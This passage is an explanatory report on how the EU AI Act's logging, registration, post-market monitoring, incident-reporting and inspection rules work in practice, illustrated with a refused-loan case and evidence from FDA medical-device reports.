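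In the declaration of conformity, the provider states that an identifiable system meets the Act's requirements. The person who signs gives their name and function. Under Article 47, a provider that draws up the declaration assumes responsibility for compliance. The document contains almost no technical information, but it prevents later disputes about who vouched for the system.

### Logs, the shortest-lived record

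High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation.

The Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that looks for wanted people in a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for the other uses in Annex III. The provider of a credit-scoring program, for example, must work out which events are relevant and whether to record the input values, the version number or the name of the employee who confirmed a refusal.

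Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The main reason for that exception is data protection law, since logs of loan decisions, for example, contain sensitive facts about individuals. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records required by financial services law. For everyone else, the minimum is six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation.

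### The EU database and systems declared not high-risk

Before release, the provider of an Annex III system must register itself and the system in an EU database. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and, for most systems, the instructions for use. The technical documentation stays with the provider. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database with less information, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

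Public authorities must register their own use of a system and may not use one that is missing from the database. Private deployers have no such duties. An inspector can therefore look up in the database which town councils use a program for allocating benefits, but has to ask the provider which lenders use its credit-scoring software.

Article 6 allows a provider to declare an Annex III system not high-risk if, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, economic situation or performance at work.

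A provider that considers its system exempt must still write down its assessment and register the system. Otherwise a misclassified system would be very hard for inspectors to find, since it would have no CE marking under the Act, no declaration and no technical file. Registration lets an inspector list every employment system that its provider considers exempt and compare the stated purpose with the stated ground for exemption. An entry for a program that "ranks applicants by suitability" deserves a closer look if the provider claims it does only preparatory work, because such ranking very likely involves profiling. The inspector can then demand the full assessment.

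The European Parliament and Council kept this registration in 2026, calling it crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability. They removed two items from the entry, the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of Member States where the system is available. An inspector in Portugal can still see which condition the provider relies on, but must request the assessment to learn the provider's reasons, and can't tell from the entry whether the system is available there.

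Article 18's ten-year rule covers the documents of high-risk systems but does not mention the assessment of a system declared exempt. A provider that believes its software falls outside Annex III altogether, or that ignores the law, leaves no entry to search for. Authorities have to find those systems through complaints, news reports or inspectors' searches of vendors' websites.

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk duties to December 2027, but not the article on registration, which formally took effect in August 2026. Since no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules apply, the registration duty has little practical effect before then.

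### Reconstructing a refused loan

Suppose that on 3 March 2028 a woman who moved to the country 14 months earlier asks an online lender for a €6,000 loan. A scoring program the lender bought from a software firm gives her 541 points, below the lender's cut-off of 560, and an employee confirms the refusal. She complains in June, and an inspector takes up the case.

The inspector starts with the log entry, which contains the time, the input values, the score, the program's version number (4.2) and the employee's name. She first checks whether the inputs match the applicant's application. If someone typed the applicant's monthly income as €320 instead of €3,200, the lender's data entry may explain the score. Here the inputs are correct.

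The inspector uses the version number to find the right part of the technical documentation. According to the record of changes, version 4.2 replaced 4.1 in January 2028, after the firm retrained the program. The inspector can therefore ignore the tests of earlier versions.

The test report for 4.2, signed on 12 January, covers 18,000 people who had borrowed from another lender and repaid. The program would have refused 1,440 of them, or 8%. But among the 400 who had lived in the country for less than two years, it would have refused 124, or 31%. The woman belongs to a group of good borrowers that the program refuses almost four times as often as good borrowers overall.

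The description of the training data suggests why. The firm trained the program on loans from two banks that accepted only customers with at least two years' residence, so the data contained no examples of recent arrivals who repaid. The Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

Finally, the inspector reads the instructions for use. If the firm told lenders there not to rely on scores for recent arrivals, this lender ignored the instruction. If the firm gave only the overall figure of 8%, it withheld a weakness it had measured.

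The records show that the program was unreliable for people like this woman, that the firm had the figures before release, and who failed to act on them. They do not prove that she would have repaid the loan.

| If this is missing | The inspector cannot establish |
|---|---|
| The log entry | Which inputs and score led to the refusal |
| The version number in the log | Which tests and training data are relevant |
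| The test report | Whether the program treats recent arrivals worse, without new tests |
| The training-data description | Why it treats them worse |
| The instructions for use | Whether the lender knew |

The log entry is the main weak point in the evidence because it is the only record that connects one person's refusal to one version of the program. If the lender is not a financial institution with longer record-keeping duties, it might lawfully have deleted the entry in September. If the woman then complained in October, the inspector would have ten years of documentation about the program but no evidence of what it did in her case. If the entry exists but lacks a version number, the inspector can infer the version from the date only if the firm recorded when each customer received each update.

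The inspector might also want to rerun her application through version 4.2 with, say, a longer period of residence, to see how much the length of her residence lowered her score. Article 18 requires the firm to keep certain documents, but not a working copy of every old version. If the firm has overwritten version 4.2, the inspector cannot run this test and has only the documents to go on.

### How complete AI documentation is now

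Nobody can yet measure the quality of Annex IV files, because the duty to write them has not begun. The closest evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Developers there describe their work in *model cards* and *dataset cards*, which are public and mostly voluntary.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026) reported that 25.4% of models on the platform came with their training settings, 16.7% with their technical limitations and 9.8% with a safety-risk assessment. Limitations were listed for half of the models that had both a research paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of those that had neither.

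Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million cards for references to the Act. Two people independently classified the matches and agreed in 95% of cases. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, contained a genuine reference. Most were short statements that the model complied or that users were responsible for complying, with little detail on how. In one card, the developer argued that a model was exempt because it was trained with too little computing power, citing a threshold that appears only in non-binding Commission guidelines. The low total is weak evidence of non-compliance, since the search missed anyone who met a requirement without naming the law, and most models on the platform are not high-risk systems.

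Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that come closer to what an inspector would need. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that 3.5% described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against Annex IV and found that technical details were usually present, but information on safety and on interpreting the model's results was largely missing.

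Smaller qualitative studies have similar findings. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with documentation templates, earlier studies and ten actual model cards. Developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability, and neglected explainability, user autonomy and fairness. This may be partly because the templates emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations, as *PASTA* (2026) reports. But some omissions are deliberate. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers documented ethical issues selectively.

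The gaps on Hugging Face can carry over into commercial products, even though a company facing fines will probably write a fuller file than a hobbyist who uploads a model for free. If the firm in the loan example builds on a freely downloaded model, Annex IV requires it to explain how it used that model and, where relevant, to describe the training data. Commercial suppliers must agree in writing to give the firm the information it needs, but anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. For exempt components, the model card may be all the firm has, and most of these cards will not contain what the inspector needs.

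These studies measure whether information is present, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is true. Checking that requires comparing the information with the system itself. Counting completed fields would not have revealed that the sepsis program scored lower at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported.

### Does the file reward paperwork over safety?

Critics of documentation duties can argue that a large company can hire specialists to write an impressive file about a mediocre system, while a small team with a safer system fails to meet the requirements because its engineers dislike writing. A complete file can also be false, like the one PIP kept for its breast implants.

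Language models strengthen this objection because they can now draft model cards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest using them to add missing compliance information, provided that the underlying model complies. If any provider can produce a fluent Annex IV file in an afternoon, an inspector learns little from seeing text under every heading.

A written claim gives the inspector something to check. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, treat the Act's assessments as a form of auditing, which they describe as a way to verify claims about AI systems. An inspector cannot verify "We take fairness seriously", but can check "Version 4.2 refuses 8% of borrowers who would repay" by asking for the test log, repeating the calculation or running the test on new data. If the result is 20%, the inspector has found a discrepancy and can see from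 the signature who was responsible for the original figure.

The written record also limits what a provider can later claim about its system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider wrote in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A brochure promising "reliable scores for every applicant" therefore counts against a provider that says it never meant its program to be used on recent arrivals. Filling in the form can also improve the system, because a provider has to measure accuracy for specific groups to report it honestly.

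Documentation is useful evidence for later checks only when its claims are precise. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues warned that the proposed Act relied on vague concepts that needed translating into verifiable criteria, and that the safeguards around providers' internal checks were too weak. Until harmonised standards set such criteria, a provider can write that accuracy is "appropriate for the intended purpose" without giving a figure that an inspector could test.

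Using documents as evidence against the people who write them can also make them write less. An engineer who suspects that the credit-scoring program fails for recent immigrants knows that a memo about it could later help an authority prove a breach. Omitting the problem from the file is also a breach, but it is much harder to prove if nobody tested for the problem. An inspector therefore needs to look for missing tests as well as false results, and to ask why a firm that sells credit scores in a country with many immigrants never measured how its program treats them.

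## Post-market monitoring and incident reports

A credit-scoring program can start to misjudge a group of borrowers two years after release, when more of them apply or their circumstances change. The provider ran the tests in the technical documentation before release, so they cannot show this. The AI Act therefore requires providers to keep collecting evidence throughout a system's lifetime and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

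### What the provider must collect

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must collect, document and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", so it cannot just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, such as the provider's own servers if it runs the system as an online service.

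The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements it met at release. If the firm stated in the CV-ranking program's file that equally qualified men and women are equally likely to reach the shortlist, it should be able to repeat that calculation with real applicants. The firm uses the results in its risk management. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

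Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. In the hospital with four connected systems, the vendor of the ward alarms therefore has a reason to study the risk scores that another vendor's product feeds into the alarms. But Article 72 does not give vendors a right to each other's data.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of change that monitoring should catch. In *covariate shift*, the people the program assesses change. For example, a supermarket chain that used an AI program to hire cashiers may start using it to hire warehouse staff, and different people apply. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the data and the outcome changes. For example, experience at a till may stop predicting who will do well once the chain installs self-checkouts.

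The firm can detect covariate shift from the applications alone. To detect concept drift, it needs to know how the people who were hired did in the job. Only the chain has that information, and nobody has it for the applicants the chain rejected.

### A monitoring plan without a binding template

The provider must base its monitoring on the plan in its technical documentation. The Act does not list what the plan must contain. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of compulsory elements. The Omnibus removed this power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

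A provider can work out from Article 72 itself that the plan should cover data sources, the method of analysis, any interaction with other AI systems and how the provider will judge continued compliance. For the CV-ranking program, a good plan might commit the firm to collecting each customer's shortlisting figures every quarter, by sex and age group. It might also require an investigation whenever the shortlisting rate for women falls below 90% of the rate for men, and name the manager who can suspend sales. A poor plan might promise only to "review customer feedback regularly".

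With a compulsory list, an inspector could have rejected the poor plan for missing an element. Now she has to argue that reviewing feedback is not active and systematic collection. She would probably be right, but the provider can dispute it, and plans from different providers will be harder to compare.

Lawmakers explained in recital 41, which appears in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, that they wanted providers to have the flexibility to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. A face-recognition gate and a credit score produce very different data, and a uniform form can encourage box-ticking. But a binding list could have required every provider to set a threshold for action while letting each choose its own.

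The guidance is due only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A firm that needs figures from its customers has to require them by contract, and many of those contracts will predate the guidance.

Manufacturers of products under Section A of Annex I may build the monitoring into plans they already have under product law, if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions may do the same for their credit-scoring and insurance systems.

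### What deployers notice and what they pass on

Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties.

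Information can get lost at several points along this route:

- The deployer monitors what the instructions tell it to monitor. If the firm never asks its customers to compare shortlisting rates, they have no duty under this article to do so.
- The Act says that deployers "may" provide performance data. Apart from risks and serious incidents, they must inform the provider only "where relevant", and the Act does not define what is relevant.
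- A deployer that reports discrimination by the program also reports that it may have broken equality law itself, since it made the hiring decisions.
- Police forces and other law enforcement bodies do not have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a face-recognition system may never learn how often it led officers to the wrong person.
- Banks can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, which lawmakers did not write to tell a software supplier how its product performs.

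Staff may also stop using a bad system without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where doctors find a triage program unhelpful and ignore it. They do not think of this as a malfunction, so they do not tell the manufacturer, which then has nothing to report. A recruiter who has learned to skip a hiring program's top three candidates might also not mention the problem.

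A provider can recover some of this information by running the program on its own servers, where it sees every input and score but not whom the customer interviewed or hired. It depends on the contract for hiring and interview records, and a large supermarket chain can refuse to share this more easily than a small shop can.

### From a death to an official response

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the authority of the country where they happened, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

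| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement, broadly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several Member States | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

Suppose a fire brigade uses a program to rank emergency calls. On 6 March 2028, the program gives low priority to a caller who smells smoke. The crew arrives 40 minutes later than it could have, and a resident dies. On 8 March, the brigade reviews the call and realises that the ranking may have caused the delay. The brigade must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

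The provider hears about the death on 9 March. It must report as soon as it suspects that the program caused the death, and within ten days at the latest. The Commission assumes that the ten days run from when the provider itself becomes aware of the death, which would make the deadline 19 March. The report may be incomplete at first.

In the draft, the Commission proposes to treat an error as a cause if the specific harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. If the resident died before a crew could have arrived, the ranking did not cause the death. The ranking can still be a cause if a human dispatcher accepted it, because indirect effects count. However, the Commission would exclude incidents caused by unexpected errors or unforeseeable use by the deployer. The provider therefore has an incentive to blame the dispatcher, and the first detailed account the authority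 receives is the provider's.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authority before altering the program in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include updating software, changing log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools.

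This rule requires the provider to inform the authority but not to get its permission. The provider could install a new version later the same day, which may well protect the next caller. But the update could also destroy the evidence unless someone keeps a copy of the old version, which Article 73 does not expressly require.

The authority then has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures. If the report arrives on 19 March, the deadline is 26 March, even though the brigade should have alerted the authority more than two weeks earlier. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it takes action. The Act sets no deadline for the provider's complete report, but the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a final report within a month of the first full notification.

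### Guidance still in draft

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May the Commission's consultation page still had only the draft.

The draft has unfinished passages, including the one on when a provider should contact its notified body. The Omnibus has also made parts of it out of date. The Commission listed machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but lawmakers have since changed the Act so that it no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add matching rules on monitoring and incident reports to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

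The Omnibus left the starting date of Articles 72 and 73 unchanged, so they have formally applied since August 2026. As with registration, they have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. They also won't cover an older system that keeps its original design, so the firm that starts selling its CV-ranking program in November 2027 and doesn't change it has no duty under the Act to monitor it or report incidents.

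Other reporting laws narrow Article 73 further. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because injuries go through the reporting system for medical devices. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties.

In its draft, the Commission applies this limit to all AI systems for critical infrastructure, reasoning that operators already report disruptions under other laws. Its example of what would remain reportable is a program that allocates power cuts during a shortage and repeatedly selects poor districts because it uses a stand-in for household income. On this reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure failures would rarely apply to the systems most likely to cause them. The reading is open to challenge, however, because the Act grants the exemption to *providers* with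 equivalent duties, and a software firm that sells to a water company may have none.

### Why discrimination rarely looks like an incident

The brigade can identify who died in the fire, when and where, and can find the call that led to the death. Discrimination by the CV-ranking program can't be tied to a single event in this way, because it shows only when someone compares the results for different groups.

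Babic and colleagues explain the same problem with a medical example. A program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, its estimates are far too high, and no report about a single patient would reveal this.

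For the same reason, a supplier may be able to see a pattern that a single employer cannot. Suppose twenty supermarket chains use the CV-ranking program, and each receives 300 applications a year from men and 300 from equally qualified women. If the program shortlists 20% of the men and 18% of the women, as in the earlier example, each chain shortlists about 60 men and 54 women, a gap that chance could easily produce. Together, the chains receive 6,000 applications from each group, roughly the number the supplier needs for a good chance of detecting the difference. The supplier would need to compare men and women within each chain before combining the results, because a chain that attracts mostly women and shortlists few people of either sex could distort the total.

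Someone also has to know which applicants belong to which group. Sex may be easy to infer from a CV, but ethnicity, disability and religion are not, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Since the Omnibus, deployers of these systems may also do so if it is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards, but they are not obliged to.

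Even when the pattern is clear, the provider must decide whether it breaks the law. That requires a legal judgment, which establishing a death does not. EU equality law lets an employer justify some practices that put women at a disadvantage, such as a physical test that is necessary for the job. Article 73 specifies how certain the provider must be that its system caused the incident, but not how certain it must be that a breach occurred.

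The Act counts any breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident, however minor. The Commission's draft would raise the threshold again, so that providers report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

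This is a reasonable concern for small authorities, but the Commission gives no number for "large scale", and a large pattern usually first appears as a few cases. In the same draft, the Commission says reporting is meant to give early warning of harmful patterns, but the warning will come late if providers wait until a pattern is large.

When a discriminatory program operates in several countries, the breach may be a widespread infringement, which the provider must report within two days of becoming aware of it. This is the shortest reporting deadline, even though this kind of breach takes the longest to discover. If the provider never compares results across groups, the deadline never begins. Such a provider would violate Article 72, but an authority would have to inspect its monitoring to find out.

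### Evidence from AI medical devices

The best evidence on how such reporting works in practice comes from the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and doctors and patients may also report. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

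Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 incident reports. Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a home blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, which matters especially for AI because a program that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. The event's date was missing from 32% of reports and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general.

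The reports were also poor evidence of what had gone wrong. Both deaths in the sample were of glucose meter users, and both reports described the death as unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease and the manufacturer reported an injury, but later traced the error to a human analyst. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports against it, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts.

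Incident reports alone can't be used to calculate how often a device fails, because the database doesn't show how many times the device was used or what share of its errors users reported. Suppose that hospitals use two devices ten million times each. Device A makes a harmful error once in 10,000 uses, for a total of 1,000 errors, and users report 1% of them. Device B makes one in 100,000 uses, for a total of 100, and users report 20%. The database then contains 10 reports about A and 20 about B, although A made ten times as many harmful errors.

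*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. These low rates are hard to interpret because AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. A nurse will see a leaking pump, but a hospital may take a year to discover that a program overlooked a tumour, and may then blame the radiologist. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which only 16% described actual harm.

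Recalls are a more reliable measure, because a manufacturer has to acknowledge a problem and act on it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these.

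About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that entered the market by the same route. The 43% may be partly inflated, since a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. But the first year still seems to be the riskiest after adjusting for this, since manufacturers recalled an estimated 3.4% of devices in that year and only about 3.1% more over the next two years combined.

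Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients or patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This supports stronger checks before release, though it doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more units and run larger complaints departments, which would lead them to find more faults even if their products were equally good.

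Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether recalled devices had public warnings. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers published through regulators in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European safety notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
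| US reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device that appeared in either source was much more likely to have been recalled, so the reports contain useful signals. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The search may have missed entries for some of them because it relied on product and manufacturer names, and others may be absent because many American devices are not sold in Europe. The table may also overstate how useful the warnings were. Manufacturers issue safety notices when they take corrective action, so a notice may announce a recall rather than predict it.

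Problems with how people used a device had one of the strongest links to recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such problems, although the numbers are too small for a precise estimate. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings that differ from the original ones.

Europe does not yet have comparable data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the part of the EU's medical-device database meant for incident reports was still not in operation in February 2026. The paper also found that the naming systems for medical devices had no codes for AI, so AI devices had to be identified partly by hand.

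Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if the training data or the conditions of use have changed significantly, and that they test performance for different groups of patients. This would reveal patterns that reports about individual patients miss. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers to collect much of this information, but the authority automatically receives only reports of serious incidents and has to request the rest.

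## What a national authority can demand

An inspector has to use her authority's legal powers to see how often a CV-ranking program shortlists women, or to try the program herself.

These powers come from two laws. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance regulation (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2024), lists the minimum powers that Member States must give their authorities over products in general. *Article 74* of the AI Act (European Commission) applies these powers to AI and adds access to training data and source code. For this purpose, every AI system covered by the Act counts as a product, and deployers count as economic operators. An inspector can therefore demand records from a supermarket chain that uses an AI system as well as from the software firm that supplies it.

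Authorities can also use the Article 14 powers on systems that are not high-risk, for instance to inspect the offices of an employer they suspect of illegal emotion recognition.

| Power | Applies to | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, data and technical information | Any operator, including deployers | The information concerns compliance or technical aspects of the system |
| Inspect business premises without notice | Any operator | The purpose is to find breaches and obtain evidence |
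| Acquire samples, under a cover identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer them | Any AI system covered by the Act | The purpose is to find breaches and obtain evidence |
| Get full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data | Providers of high-risk systems | Access is relevant and limited to what the authority's tasks require |
| Get access to source code | High-risk systems | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |

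Member States can let the authority use its Article 14 powers on its own decision, require it to work through another public body, or make it apply to a court first. An inspector may therefore be able to enter a software firm's office immediately in one country but need a judge's approval in another. Authorities must also use these powers proportionately, taking into account the harm that the breach causes or could cause.

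### From documents to source code

The power to demand documents covers information in any format, wherever the company stores it, so the company cannot refuse because its files are on a server in California. The inspector may take copies. She can also ask how many units of the product the company has sold and which of its other products share the same technical characteristics, which helps her find out how far a fault has spread. If she cannot get the information because the company is in another Member State, she can ask the authority there, which must normally supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

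An inspection can uncover what a company would leave out of its reply to a written request, such as a bias test that is missing from the technical documentation but still on an engineer's laptop. A market surveillance authority may arrive without warning, unlike PIP's assessor, which always gave notice of its visits. The authority can use any document, statement or other information as evidence, whatever its format.

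Inspectors usually acquire samples of ordinary products by buying them in a shop. For the CV-ranking program, the inspector could pose as a small retailer, subscribe and upload CVs. The cover identity prevents the firm from giving her a better version than its real customers receive.

Article 74 lets authorities remotely carry out inspections and acquire and examine samples. This suits software that runs on the provider's servers, but the Act does not explain what an unannounced remote inspection would involve. If the inspector needs the firm to give her an account on its internal systems, the firm will know about the inspection in advance.

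Providers of high-risk systems must also give authorities full access to the data used for training, validation and testing. Where appropriate, the authority can get this access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program query another. The inspector in the earlier loan example could use an API to count the recent immigrants in the training data without copying millions of loan records. However, Article 78 limits authorities' requests to data that are strictly necessary.

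This right to training data applies only to high-risk systems. If a provider has declared its system exempt, the inspector may have to rely on the general powers in Article 14 until she establishes that the system is high-risk.

The authority must make a reasoned request to see source code. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and it must first have exhausted tests, audits and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Suppose a firm says its credit-scoring program ignores postcodes, but an inspector finds that otherwise identical applications get different scores in different districts. If neither the documentation nor the training data explains the difference, she has a good case for examining the code.

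The Act does not specify who decides whether the other checks were sufficient. The authority will have to make the first judgment, and the provider may be able to challenge that judgment under national law, which could delay access considerably.

Article 14 does not attach these conditions to reverse engineering. If a firm sells its program as a file that customers install, an inspector can buy a copy and take it apart without trying every other method first. If the firm runs the program on its own servers, customers never receive a copy, so the inspector has nothing to take apart and cannot examine the program as closely without the firm's help.

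### Authorities may already test systems on the market

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission wanted competent authorities to be able to test AI applications where appropriate. These powers largely give them that ability, since an authority can now obtain a system after its release, examine it and use the results as evidence. Lawmakers clearly expected authorities to run tests, because testing is one of the checks to try before asking for source code.

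Under the market surveillance regulation, Member States may also let authorities recover the full cost of their work, including tests, from an operator that has broken the rules. If the system passes, the authority has to pay for the test.

### Weights, live systems and deployers

The law is less clear about a trained model's *weights*, the numbers it learns during training that largely determine what it does. Article 74 mentions documentation, data sets and source code, but not weights. The source code of a CV-ranking program may show how the program loads and runs a model, but almost nothing about why it ranks one applicant above another.

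An authority could argue that weights are data on technical aspects of the product, which it can demand under Article 14. This seems the most natural reading, because that power is broad and expressly includes embedded software where access is necessary to assess compliance. A provider could reply that weights are at least as commercially sensitive as source code and deserve the same protection. It could add that Annex VII expressly lets notified bodies examine a trained model, but only as a last resort, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted market surveillance authorities to have easier access.

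Access to live systems is also uncertain. Article 74 provides for API access to documentation and data sets but does not mention queries to the running system. The inspector can query the CV-ranking program through the account she acquired, but only on the same terms as other customers. To detect the small gap in shortlisting rates from the earlier example, she needs about 12,000 CVs. If a small retailer's subscription allows 500 a month, the test would take two years. She could ask the firm to raise the limit, but neither article expressly requires the firm to agree.

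An authority can examine some systems only through the deployer. The supermarket chain, for example, may have changed the program's scoring weights and shortlist cut-off, and it does not sell its version to anyone. The inspector can demand the chain's records and enter its offices, but the right to full data access applies only to providers. She might want to send the chain fictitious job applications. However, Article 14 mentions a cover identity only for acquiring samples, so whether she may pose as an applicant probably depends on national law.

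A bank that builds a scoring program for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it must give the authority access to its training data. However, an inspector cannot buy a copy of the program, because the bank does not sell it.

Lawmakers defined the AI Office's powers more explicitly than those of national authorities. The Office can order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. National authorities may be able to do much the same under Article 14, but a reluctant company could argue from the difference in wording that they can't. The power to order companies to preserve data would be particularly useful to national authorities, because some deployers can lawfully delete logs after six months.

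### When an equality body wants to investigate

A rejected applicant may complain to an equality body rather than a market surveillance authority. Article 77 gives rights to *fundamental-rights bodies*, the national public bodies that enforce laws on matters such as discrimination and data protection. Ireland has designated nine of them.

The European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows the 2024 wording, which let these bodies request documentation on Annex III systems without specifying whom they had to ask. They could therefore approach the provider or deployer directly, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Under the amended article on EUR-Lex, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

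The amendment also lets them request information as well as documentation, and removes the limit to Annex III systems. The material must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

If the documentation does not establish whether someone has broken fundamental-rights law, a fundamental-rights body can make a reasoned request for a test. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The Omnibus left this rule unchanged, so the body can request tests only of high-risk systems, although it can now obtain documents about other systems.

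Suppose several women complain to an equality body about the supermarket chain. The body asks the market surveillance authority for the CV-ranking program's technical documentation. The authority obtains it from the firm, and the body finds an overall accuracy figure but no comparison of shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women. The body then asks the authority to have the program tested, explaining why it cannot judge discrimination without that comparison, and the authority has to organise the test. The equality body cannot use Article 77 to run the test on its own.

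The body's influence over the test depends on what "close involvement" means. In December 2025, a subgroup of the AI Board, where Member States coordinate their work on the Act, was due to discuss a draft note on Article 77. The draft required authorities to consult the body on the test plan and share detailed results, according to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025). Under the draft, a "reasonable time" would depend on the urgency, the complexity of the test and the authority's capacity.

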